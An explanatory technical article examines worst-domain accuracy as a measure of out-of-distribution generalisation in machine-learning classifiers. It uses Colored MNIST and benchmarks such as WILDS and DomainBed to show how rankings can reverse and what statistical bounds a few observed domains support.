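# Worst-domain accuracy as a measure of out-of-distribution generalisation, and when it misleads

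## What is worst-domain accuracy meant to measure?

Worst-domain accuracy is the lowest accuracy that a machine-learning model reaches on any one of a set of data sources. Researchers use it to judge out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, which is how well a model works on data unlike its training data. Most of these models are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to assign a label such as "cow" or "tumour" to an input. The usual test of a classifier draws training and test examples at random from one pool, so a high score is evidence only that the classifier will do well on more data from that pool. But a tumour detector may be used in hospitals that supplied no training images. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts of this kind, such as between hospitals, wildlife cameras or countries. Models trained in the standard way did substantially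 worse out of distribution on all ten, though the researchers had chosen the datasets partly because they show such a drop.

### Cows on grass, cows on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses photographs of cows and camels to explain the problem. Most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then misclassify an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

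Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. Each country is a domain, which is a source or setting of data with its own probability distribution over images and labels. (Many papers call this an "environment".) The shape of the animal is an invariant feature, because its relation to the label is the same in every domain where the model has to work. The background is a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in these two countries but in a third may be unrelated to the label or predict the opposite one.

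A small regression problem from the same paper illustrates the difference. Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², which differs between domains, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone is X₁ in every domain. The best prediction from both inputs gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 10/11 in a domain with σ² = 10 and 20/21 in a domain with σ² = 20. This changing weight marks X₂ as a spurious feature, even though X₂ predicts Y very well in both domains.

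### The target, and what stands in for it

The observed domains are those for which labelled data exist, whether for training, validation or testing. The target domains are all the domains in which the model is supposed to work, observed or not. For the cow classifier they might include deserts and beaches that nobody has photographed yet. A model's OOD accuracy is its lowest accuracy over all target domains. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, define the goal of training accordingly, as do Arjovsky and colleagues:

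$$f_{\text{OOD}} = \arg\min_{f}\ \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R_e(f)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is the set of target domains and $R_e(f)$ is the error of model $f$ in domain $e$: one minus accuracy for a classifier, the mean squared error for a regression. In words: for each candidate model, find the target domain in which its error is largest, then choose the model whose largest error is smallest. (In training, a smooth loss function usually takes the place of the error.)

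Which rule has the smallest worst-case error depends on which conditions belong to $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. Arjovsky and colleagues admit hypothetical conditions as well as real ones, so long as the average relation between the label and its causes stays intact. In their regression problem, one such condition fixes X₂ at a million. Any rule that gives X₂ some weight can then have an arbitrarily large error, and only the rule that ignores X₂ keeps its largest error finite. But if only σ² varies, and it always lies between 10 and 20, a rule with weight 20/21 on X₂ and 1/21 on X₁ has an error just under 1 throughout, while the rule that uses X₁ alone has an error of 10 to 20. The case for invariant features therefore depends on a prior judgement about how far conditions can change. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) write in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*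 that no model can generalise to arbitrary domains, so the choice of the set encodes one's assumptions about which domains may turn up.

Outside artificial problems, nobody can compute the OOD accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy over all the target domains, because nobody has data from all of them. Evaluators instead compute the observed worst accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy over the observed domains on which they score the model.

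For a single fixed model, the worst accuracy over the observed domains either equals the OOD accuracy or overstates it, sampling noise aside. This is because the observed domains are a subset of the target domains, and the minimum over a subset is never below the minimum over the whole set. A comparison between two models can still be wrong, since one may lose far more accuracy than the other in the unseen domains. Ye and colleagues found cases of ranking reversal, in which the model with the higher observed worst accuracy has the lower OOD accuracy.

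### Why a minimum and not a mean

A model's average accuracy can be high even when its accuracy in one domain is low. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, show how large the difference can be. Their Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. A standard network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst combination of bird and background. If a combination like that were one hospital's patients, the model would be wrong about 40% of them despite its high average accuracy.

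Worst-domain accuracy is also useful when we know which domains will occur but not in what proportions, because accuracy on any mixture of them is at least as high as accuracy on the worst one. The error on a mixture is a weighted average of the errors in the separate domains, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Sagawa and colleagues use this fact to show that the worst case over all possible mixtures equals the worst case over the single domains.

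The mean is the better target when the proportions are known and errors can offset each other. A biologist who estimates animal numbers from several hundred cameras may care about the total and very little about the worst camera. Koh and colleagues typically use the average for unseen domains and reserve the minimum for known subpopulations, such as demographic groups. Ye and colleagues concede that some problems do not need invariant features, because the objective may be the mean or the target set may be so small that the varying features stay strongly correlated with the label throughout. They set these "weak" problems aside. Quantile targets, such as the accuracy that a model attains in 95% of domains, lie between the mean and the minimum. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, devotes a chapter to training for them.

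Even where the worst case is what matters, a domain with blurred images or unreliable labels can determine the worst-domain accuracy of every model, good or bad. One remedy, which Arjovsky and colleagues discuss for training, is to subtract from each domain's error a baseline that reflects how hard the domain is, but the choice of baseline is another assumption.

### Three ways to obtain the number

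Two papers can use "worst-domain accuracy" for the results of different experiments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced the DomainBed test suite, separates procedures for model selection, the choice among training settings, by what each assumes. The same distinctions apply to reporting results.

The evaluator can hold out part of each training domain and score the model on those parts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz pool the parts into one validation set. To get a minimum, the evaluator instead scores each part separately and takes the lowest score. This procedure assumes that future data will resemble the training data. It doesn't test the model on a new domain, so a cow classifier that relies on grass can easily score well.

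Leave-one-domain-out evaluation trains a model on N − 1 of the N observed domains, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain. DomainBed averages the N scores, which makes sense if the domains are random draws from some larger population and the aim is good expected performance over that population. In *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024) use the largest of the N errors as one component of a different measure. They also point out that the N scores come from N different models, while the deployed model is another one, trained on all N domains. The lowest of the N scores is therefore not strictly an upper bound on the OOD accuracy of the final model, which was trained on one more domain.

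With *a separate set of test domains*, the evaluator trains one model and scores it on domains that contributed nothing to training. The tumour dataset in *WILDS* has five hospitals, with some used for training and a different one for testing, so its worst-domain test accuracy is just the accuracy on that one hospital. The wildlife dataset has 323 cameras and also uses different ones for training and testing. This approach comes closest to real use, but the test domains are still observed domains in the sense above.

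A separate test set also loses its value if researchers tune on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call selecting models by test-domain accuracy an "oracle" method. They limit it to 20 evaluations on the test domain per algorithm and still do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark.

### Worst domain and worst group

Worst-group accuracy resembles worst-domain accuracy but often poses an easier problem. Sagawa and colleagues define a group as a combination of label and spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups, one for each pairing of two kinds of bird with two backgrounds. The groups are defined in advance, every training example has a group label, and the same four groups appear at test time, so the minimum is taken over a complete list. The remaining difficulty is statistical, because the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. When the test domains are unseen, the list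 of domains is incomplete, and more images from the observed domains will not complete it.

Known groups give this security only while the distribution within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell notably when the mix of species changed within the minority group of Waterbirds. A shift within a group in effect adds a target domain that is not among the four listed groups.

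Using group labels may also make comparisons between methods unfair. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that selecting a model by worst-group validation accuracy amounts to oracle selection for any method that is supposed to work without group labels.

### Four training methods

Comparisons of worst-domain accuracy mostly involve the same few training methods.

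- Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training. It minimises the average error over the pooled data and makes no use of domain labels.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest error among the training domains or groups, and so trains directly for the observed worst case. Large networks can fit every training example, which leaves no worst group to improve, and Sagawa and colleagues got the full benefit only after they added strong regularisation (constraints that keep a network from fitting its training data perfectly).
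- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a representation of the input on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Its practical version adds a penalty to the average error wherever a rescaling of the model's outputs would lower the error in some domain; *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that this version can miss the invariance even in very simple problems and generalise worse than ERM.
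- Risk extrapolation (REx), from Krueger and colleagues, penalises differences in error between training domains, in its simpler form through their variance. It may raise the error in the easiest domain to bring the domains level.

### Colored MNIST

Checking a substitute against the real OOD accuracy requires a problem where all the target domains are available. The usual choice is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. The construction has three steps.

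1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one that the classifier has to predict.
3. Colour the image red or green so that the colour matches the final label with probability *a*. This agreement rate is the only thing that differs between domains.

A classifier that identifies the digit perfectly and ignores the colour scores 0.75 in every domain because the noise in the second step makes a quarter of its answers wrong. A classifier that uses only the colour scores *a*. The digit is the invariant feature and the colour is the spurious one.

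Ordinary training favours the colour when it predicts the label more accurately than the digit does. In a domain with *a* = 0.9, the colour is right and the digit wrong in 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% of images, and the reverse is true in 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%. When the two disagree, then, the colour is right three times out of four. As long as *a* exceeds 0.75, a classifier that uses both features can be no more accurate than one that uses the colour alone.

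In the original experiment, the training domains had agreement rates of 0.8 and 0.9, and the test domain had a rate of 0.1. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on greyscale copies of the images reached 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the ceiling of 75%.

Most papers give a flip rate, the probability that the colour does *not* match the label, and the agreement rate *a* is one minus that. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) write *e* for the flip rate in *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?*, so *a* = 1 − *e*. Hwang and colleagues describe their parameter as a flip probability in one place and use it as an agreement rate in another. The slip is harmless because swapping red and green turns one reading into the other.

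| Experiment | Parameter as published | Agreement rate *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues, training | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| Arjovsky and colleagues, test | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ye and colleagues, two domains | 0.0, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.9 |
| Ye and colleagues, five domains | 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 |
| Hwang and colleagues, introductory example | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 |

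If the target domains cover every agreement rate from 0 to 1, we can calculate the OOD accuracy without an experiment. The digit-only classifier scores 0.75, and the colour-only classifier scores 0 because it gets every image wrong in the domain where colour and label never match.

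## How can the better-scoring model be the worse one?

Two classifiers and three domains are enough to produce a ranking reversal. Suppose an evaluator has to choose between the colour-only and the digit-only classifier using Colored MNIST images from domains with agreement rates of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the rates Hwang and colleagues use to introduce the problem. The colour classifier's worst observed accuracy is 0.80, the lowest of the three rates, while the digit classifier scores 0.75 in every domain. An evaluator who goes by worst observed accuracy will choose the colour classifier by five percentage points.

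This choice is badly wrong if the target domains cover every agreement rate from 0 to 1, because the colour classifier's OOD accuracy is then 0, as calculated above, while the digit classifier's is still 0.75. More images from the same three domains would only make the evaluator surer of the five-point lead.

The result holds even without the extreme domain in which colour and label never match. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* approximates OOD accuracy by drawing ten rates at random between 0 and 1 and taking the worst score. The smallest of ten such draws is 1/11 on average, so the colour classifier would typically score about 0.09, still far below 0.75.

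### The condition for a reversal

Let $O$ be the set of observed agreement rates and $T$ the set of target rates, which contains $O$. The colour classifier has an observed worst accuracy of $\min O$ and an OOD accuracy of $\min T$. For the digit classifier both numbers are 0.75. Colour therefore wins on the observed domains and loses on the target domains exactly when

$$\min_{a \in O} a \;>\; 0.75 \;>\; \min_{a \in T} a .$$

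In words: every observed rate lies above 0.75, and some target rate lies below it.

With these two classifiers, the measure can wrongly favour colour but cannot wrongly favour digits. If the digit classifier has the higher observed worst accuracy, the rate in some observed domain must be below 0.75. That domain is also a target domain, so the colour classifier's OOD accuracy is below 0.75 too.

The threshold of 0.75 comes from the label noise. If the construction flipped 10% of the labels instead of 25%, the digit classifier would score 0.90 everywhere and beat the colour classifier's 0.80. A classifier that uses a spurious feature can score higher on the observed domains only if a classifier that uses the invariant feature makes errors there, either because the labels are noisy or because the invariant feature is hard to recognise.

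A similar condition holds for any two models. Let $V$ be a model's observed worst accuracy and let $d$ be the amount by which $V$ overstates its OOD accuracy. Model A beats model B on the observed domains but has the lower OOD accuracy exactly when

$$0 < V_A - V_B < d_A - d_B .$$

In the example, colour leads by 0.05, but the measure overstates its OOD accuracy by 0.80 and that of the digit classifier by nothing.

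Trained networks often use both features to some degree, and the problem is just as severe for them. Suppose a classifier goes by the digit on a random share $q$ of the images and by the colour on the rest. Its observed worst accuracy is $0.75q + 0.80(1 - q)$, or $0.80 - 0.05q$, and its OOD accuracy is $0.75q$. As $q$ rises from 0 to 1, the observed worst accuracy falls by five points while the OOD accuracy rises by 75. Ranking such classifiers by observed worst accuracy therefore exactly reverses their order by OOD accuracy.

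### A fourth domain at 0.70

Now suppose the evaluator obtains a fourth domain, with an agreement rate of 0.70. The colour classifier's observed worst accuracy drops to 0.70, the digit classifier's stays at 0.75, and the evaluator correctly chooses the digit classifier. If the fourth domain's agreement rate were 0.76 instead, the evaluator would still choose the colour classifier.

But the colour classifier's number is still wrong by 70 points. The table shows how the value and the ranking can go wrong separately as the fourth domain moves away from the first three. The target rates run from 0 to 1 throughout.

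| Observed agreement rates | Colour, observed worst | Digits, observed worst | Overstatement for colour | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | wrong |
| the same and 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | right |
| the same and 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 | right |
| the same and 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | right |

The evaluator needs only one domain beyond 0.75 to rank these two classifiers correctly, but needs the colour classifier's worst domain, or one very close to it, to estimate that classifier's worst-domain accuracy. Whether a wrong ranking or a wrong estimate matters more depends on the decision. Someone choosing between the two classifiers needs only the ranking to be right. But a hospital that requires 65% accuracy in every domain, and has only the colour classifier to consider, would approve it based on the observed 0.70, even though it will be wrong about every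 image in some domain.

An extra domain that corrects the choice between finished classifiers may still be too mild to change what ordinary training produces. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports an experiment on Colored MNIST, where the usual domains have agreement rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. When the researchers added a domain at 0.7, the standard methods' worst accuracy remained very different from their median accuracy. The two were much closer when the added domain was instead at 0.2, where the colour usually points to the wrong label.

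At least for ERM, the average agreement rate in the training data explains this. When the domain at 0.1 is the test domain, equal amounts of data from 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have an average agreement rate of 0.80, so colour is a better predictor than the digit in the pooled data. Replacing 0.7 with 0.2 lowers the average to 0.63, and the digit becomes the better predictor. The threshold is 0.75 both for ERM and for the choice between finished classifiers, but it applies to the average rate for ERM and to the lowest observed rate for that choice.

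### What trained networks do

Ye and colleagues found the reversal in real networks. In their first experiment they compared ERM with IRM on three domains from Colored MNIST, holding out each in turn. In all three cases, ERM had the higher accuracy on the test domain but IRM had the higher OOD accuracy.

The comparison was designed to test cross-validation, which selects the model with the highest *average* accuracy over the held-out domains. But the result is an equally strong objection to selecting by worst-domain accuracy. If one method scores higher on each of three domains, its lowest score is also higher, as are its mean and median. No summary that simply rewards higher accuracy could therefore have selected IRM.

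An appendix to the same paper extends the test to models that differ only in penalty strength. The training domains had flip rates of 0.0 and 0.1 (agreement rates of 1.0 and 0.9). Ye and colleagues trained networks with IRM and REx at penalty strengths of 0, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000. At 0, both methods reduce to ERM. They ran each method 500 times at each strength and scored the networks on a test domain with a flip rate of 0.2 or 0.3.

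As the penalty increased, OOD accuracy rose, but accuracy on the test domain with a flip rate of 0.2 fell. An evaluator tuning the penalty on this domain would therefore have favoured the weakest penalty, which gave the worst model. The two-classifier condition predicts this result. The agreement rate is 0.8, so a network that relies less on colour and more on digits shifts from a feature that is right 80% of the time to one that is right at most 75% of the time.

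At a flip rate of 0.3, both IRM and REx had their highest test accuracy with a penalty of 50. The networks selected for that accuracy had a lower OOD accuracy than random guessing, which scores 0.5 when two labels are equally common. Random guessing would still have come last on the test domain.

This second result is more surprising. The test domain's agreement rate is 0.7, which is below 0.75, so a perfect digit classifier would have beaten colour there. The likely explanation is that the networks with strong penalties were not perfect digit classifiers. In the original Colored MNIST experiment, IRM reached only 66.9% on its test domain, and a classifier with that accuracy loses to colour at an agreement rate of 0.7. Ye and colleagues don't test this explanation; they remark only that the relationship becomes more complicated. If this explanation is right, the threshold that matters in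 practice is the accuracy the available invariant model attains, not the 0.75 ceiling. An evaluator whose best digit network scores 67% would still choose colour after adding the fourth domain at 0.70.

*Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by several of the same researchers, reports a similar result. Among models trained on Colored MNIST, those with higher validation accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. These experiments all use one artificial dataset, so they show that real training can produce reversals, but not how often it does so on other datasets.

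### Distance to the model's own worst domain

Test accuracy sometimes rises with OOD accuracy and sometimes moves in the opposite direction. In the appendix, Ye and colleagues attribute this mainly to the "distance" between the test domain and the domain where the model does worst. If the two are the same domain, test accuracy equals OOD accuracy. As the distance grows, test accuracy becomes less informative about OOD accuracy and can be misleading.

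They don't define this distance formally, but it is easy to calculate in the colour example. The colour classifier's worst domain has an agreement rate of 0, so a test domain at 0.80 is 0.80 away from it and overstates the classifier's OOD accuracy by the same amount. The digit classifier is equally accurate in every domain, so any test domain gives its OOD accuracy correctly. For the mixed classifier, which uses the digit on a share *q* of images, a test domain at rate *a* overstates OOD accuracy by (1 − *q*)*a*. The same test domain therefore overstates OOD accuracy most for the model that relies most on colour.

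The worst domain differs between models, so calling a test domain "hard" is incomplete without saying for which model. For example, a classifier that had learned the colours the wrong way round would do worst at an agreement rate of 1, where the ordinary colour classifier is perfect.

Their animal example has the same structure. Suppose we have photographs of cows in grasslands, woods and forests but hardly any in deserts. The three backgrounds differ in many ways, but all are green. A classifier that relies on green will do well on all three, and better than one that relies on the animal's shape, but it will do worst in the desert. Testing it on another kind of forest would not show how it performs there.

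In the later framework paper, Ye and colleagues quantify how far the observed domains are from covering the targets. They measure how much the distribution of a feature, given the label, varies between domains. They show that in Colored MNIST this variation grows from the observed to the target domains in proportion to the range of the rates. For observed rates between 0.80 and 0.90 and target rates between 0 and 1, it grows by a factor of ten. A change in colour that lowers accuracy by ten points across the observed domains can therefore lower it by a hundred across the target domains, whereas a feature that doesn't vary across the observed domains doesn't vary across the targets either.

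An evaluator can't measure how far a test domain is from a model's worst domain without knowing the worst domain, and an evaluator who knew it could test the model there. This diagnosis can therefore explain failures after they happen, but it is useful beforehand mainly as a prompt to ask what all the observed domains have in common, such as green backgrounds or a high agreement rate.

### Why cross-validation doesn't help

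Leave-one-domain-out evaluation still ranks the colour classifier first in the worked example, although it seems better suited to the problem than a fixed test set because every observed domain takes a turn as the unfamiliar one. A network that learns colour scores 0.80, 0.85 or 0.90, depending on which domain is held out. Its average is 0.85 and its minimum is 0.80, against 0.75 for a network that learns digits, so it leads by ten points on the average and five on the minimum. Changing the held-out domain never tests the networks at a rate below 0.75, where the colour classifier would do worse than the digit classifier.

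Two more recent papers report similar results, though neither isolates this mechanism. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) found, on another set of coloured digits, that selecting models by accuracy on a held-out training domain missed some that did better in testing. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tried a different selection rule on natural images. The rule improved the leave-one-domain-out score in all 14 tasks but improved accuracy on the target domain in only five.

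Training directly for the worst observed domain, as group DRO does, has the same problem. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a model that minimises the largest training-domain error is also a stationary point of some weighted average of those errors, meaning that small changes to the model bring no first-order improvement in that average. A weighted mixture of Colored MNIST domains is another Colored MNIST domain, whose agreement rate is the weighted average of theirs. Any mixture of domains with rates of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 therefore has a rate of at least 0.80, at which colour predicts the label better than the digit does.

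With the fourth domain at 0.70, group DRO has an advantage over ERM because it can put all the weight on that domain and bring the rate below 0.75, while ERM's equal weights leave it at about 0.81. Reweighting can increase the influence of a domain that reveals the problem only if the training data already include one.

### Is the example rigged?

The Colored MNIST example is contrived, which limits what it can show. The dataset's designers chose the noise that holds the digit classifier down to 0.75, and whoever sets up the example chooses observed rates just above that number and target rates far below it. The example proves that a reversal is possible even with unlimited data from each observed domain. Ye and colleagues call such situations "quite common", but they support this with the cow illustration and a general argument rather than a count. Whether natural benchmarks behave this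 way is a separate empirical question.

A deeper objection is that it is unfair to blame this measure, because no measure could succeed here without an assumption about the target domains. The later framework paper gives an example. In every observed domain, images with label 0 have a red background and images with label 1 have a blue one, while in every other domain the colours are swapped. The observed data don't show whether the task is to distinguish digits or colours. Ye and colleagues classify the problem as unlearnable.

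Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, study how to build diagnostic tools for rural populations from the data of well-funded hospitals. Each observed domain rules out the classifiers whose error there exceeds some tolerance. They argue that, without assumptions connecting the observed domains to the targets, the data give no basis for preferring one remaining classifier to another. They therefore ask only that the learned classifier do about as well on a new domain as the worst of the remaining classifiers.

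This standard guarantees very little in the colour example. With a tolerance of 0.25, both classifiers pass, since the colour classifier has errors of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 and the digit classifier has an error of 0.25 throughout. In a domain where colour and label never match, the worse of the two, the colour classifier, is wrong about every image, so the standard guarantees no accuracy at all. Dwork and colleagues intend this result when the observed domains are uninformative. Tightening the tolerance to 0.20 makes things worse, because it eliminates the digit classifier and keeps the colour classifier.

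Ye and colleagues concede that their goal is unrealistic without any assumption about the target domains. They assume that features invariant across the observed domains are also invariant across the target domains, and say that otherwise one can only collect more domains. Under this assumption, the observed data give a reason to distrust colour, because the colour classifier's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80 across the three domains while the digit classifier's stays the same. Taking the minimum discards this information, and Ye and colleagues propose a stability index to recover it.

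This is a good reply to the charge that no measure could do better, but it requires more than the stated assumption. Digits can stay reliable even if colour never falls below 0.75. If the agreement rate in the target domains never drops under 0.76, colour has the higher OOD accuracy, and selecting by the observed minimum gives the right classifier. Ye and colleagues set aside such problems as "weak", but scores on the observed domains can't rule out that a given application is one of them.

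The assumption can also fail outright. If the three observed rates had all been 0.85, colour would have looked exactly as stable as the digits and ten points more accurate, so any rule based on accuracy and stability in those domains would have chosen it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this gap and consider it unrealistic to require a model to avoid features that vary only in unobserved domains.

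## What do a few observed domains say about unseen ones?

OOD accuracy cannot exceed the worst observed accuracy, no matter how the observed domains came about. This ceiling, described earlier, is strict only if the measured accuracies are exact. The minimum of several noisy scores tends to fall below the true minimum, because the lowest score often comes from a domain with an unlucky sample. If a model's true accuracy is 0.75 in each of four domains and the evaluator tests it on 100 images from each, the lowest score will be about 4.5 points too low on average. Testing on more images per domain reduces this error, but not the uncertainty that comes from having only four domains.

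### An exact floor for mixtures

As noted earlier, the observed worst accuracy is also a floor for every mixture of the observed domains, such as a clinic that draws 70% of its patients from the population of one observed hospital and 30% from that of another. If each example comes from observed domain $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and $A_i(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ in that domain, its accuracy on the mixture is

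$$A_\pi(f) = \sum_i \pi_i A_i(f) \;\ge\; \min_i A_i(f) \sum_i \pi_i = \min_i A_i(f).$$

The floor is exact because a mixture with all its weight on the worst domain reaches it. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) uses a more general version of this argument, in which any continuous convex function of the weights reaches its maximum with all the weight on a single domain.

This floor follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds even for a model that the evaluator chose for its scores on these same domains, as long as the accuracies are exact. For the colour classifier on Colored MNIST domains with agreement rates of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the floor is 0.80.

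A domain that seems to lie between two others isn't necessarily a mixture of them. If one hospital stains its slides dark and another stains them light, a third that uses a medium stain will produce slides unlike those from either. A model's worst-domain accuracy on the first two hospitals is a lower bound on its accuracy on any mixture of their slides, but its accuracy at the third could be lower.

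If an unseen domain is not a mixture of the observed ones, the observed scores alone don't guarantee anything about accuracy on it. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu give the example of observed populations that are all identical and a new one that differs markedly from them. There is then little reason to expect what a model learned to carry over, and adding more copies of the same population wouldn't change this.

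Guaranteeing accuracy in an unseen domain requires further information, such as its distance from the observed domains. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) bounds the error in a target domain by the error on a mixture plus a term proportional to the distance between the target and the mixture. For plain accuracy, a suitable distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between two domains. It is 0.70 between Colored MNIST domains with rates of 0.80 and 0.10. The bound therefore guarantees the colour classifier an accuracy of 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 in the second domain, which matches its actual accuracy. But it guarantees the digit classifier only 0.05, far below its actual accuracy of 0.75. An evaluator with no data from the target wouldn't know the distance either.

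### If domains are random draws

One can go further by making causal assumptions about how domains can differ, or by making assumptions about how the observed domains were selected. Robey notes that nobody can solve the worst-case problem over all domains from a finite subset without some restriction, and treats training and test domains as random draws from one distribution over domains. If the domains are hospitals, each hospital is then a single data point, as a patient would be in ordinary statistics.

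Suppose the model was fixed before the evaluator drew $m$ domains to test it on, and the evaluator then draws one more. The $m + 1$ domains are exchangeable, which *MultiRisk* (2025) informally describes as every ordering being equally likely. The chance that the model does worse on the new domain than on all the others is therefore $1/(m+1)$, or less if ties can occur. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) uses the same kind of reasoning for predictions with error margins. The margins fail only if the new environment is unusual compared with the observed ones, and exchangeability limits how likely that is.

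With four observed domains, a new domain has at most a 20% chance of being worse than all of them. This figure is an average over all the sets of four that the evaluator could have drawn, and the chance is lower for sets that include a very hard domain. A claim about the chance for one particular set must include a confidence level.

To derive one, pick a share $\varepsilon$, say 10%, and call the 10% of domains in which the model does worst its bad domains. If more than 10% of all domains are worse than the observed worst, every one of the $m$ draws must have missed the bad domains. A single draw misses them with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, and $m$ independent draws all miss them with probability $(1 - \varepsilon)^m$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

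$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}.$$

Testing a model on $m$ domains gives a bound on the share of all domains where it does worse than its worst observed accuracy. With 95% confidence, that share is at most 53% for $m = 4$, 5% for $m = 59$ and 0.9% for $m = 323$. For large $m$, the bound is roughly $3/m$.

The formula comes from a general method that takes limits from the ranked values in a sample, which *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) traces to a 1941 paper by the statistician Samuel Wilks. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) uses the formula to decide how many measurements a contaminated site needs, and gets the same numbers, 59 for a 5% share and 299 for a 1% share. The method also works with the second-worst score, which helps if the worst score might come from a broken camera, but the 5% guarantee then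 takes 93 domains instead of 59.

Few benchmarks have that many domains. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, counted the domains in DomainBed and *WILDS*. The table applies both formulas to some of their counts, as if every domain were drawn at random and available for testing.

| Benchmark | Domains | Chance that a new domain is worse than all of them | Share of worse domains, 95% confidence |
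|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 | 25% | 63% |
| PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita | 4 | 20% | 53% |
| Camelyon17 (tumours, by hospital) | 5 | 17% | 45% |
| DomainNet, Rotated MNIST | 6 | 14% | 39% |
| GlobalWheat | 47 | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 80 | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 323 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | 120,084 | 0.0008% | 0.0025% |

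These figures are too favourable, because the derivation requires domains that played no part in training. Camelyon17 has only one test hospital, so $m$ is 1, which means a new hospital has up to a 50% chance of being worse than the test hospital. The upper bound on the share of worse hospitals, at 95% confidence, is also 95%. Leave-one-domain-out evaluation tests on all four PACS domains, but it tests a different model on each. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) similarly concludes that, with a practical number of source domains, trying to estimate average error over the whole distribution of domains is uninformative.

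Both formulas count the worse domains without showing how much worse they are. If a model fails completely in one domain out of 1,000, its OOD accuracy is 0, but 323 random draws would miss that domain 72% of the time. Random sampling can support a claim about most domains (a quantile), but it doesn't bound the minimum over all of them. Using the spread of observed scores to estimate how low the unseen ones go requires a further assumption, about the shape of the distribution.

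The worst accuracy observed also depends on which domains are drawn. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) reports a simulation with a first sample of 59 values and 1,000 later samples of the same size. In 234 of the later samples, the maximum was higher than in the first. Before either of two such samples is drawn, the chance that the second will have the higher maximum is one half, by symmetry. Two teams that test the same model on 59 random domains each will therefore usually publish different worst-case figures, even if neither makes a mistake.

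### Choosing a model on the same domains

The formulas no longer apply if the evaluator chose the model by its scores on the same $m$ domains. If a single model does badly on many domains, a sample of $m$ domains is unlikely to miss all of them. Among a hundred such models, though, the sample may well miss all the bad domains of at least one, and that model is then more likely to be chosen because its observed worst-domain accuracy is high.

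When $K$ fixed candidates are tested on $m$ domains, the chance that at least one does worse than its own observed worst in more than a share $\varepsilon$ of domains is at most $K(1 - \varepsilon)^m$. The 95% upper bound on that share is therefore $1 - (0.05/K)^{1/m}$. With four observed domains, the bound rises from 53% for one candidate to 85% for 100. Bringing it down to 5% takes 59 domains for one candidate and 149 for 100.

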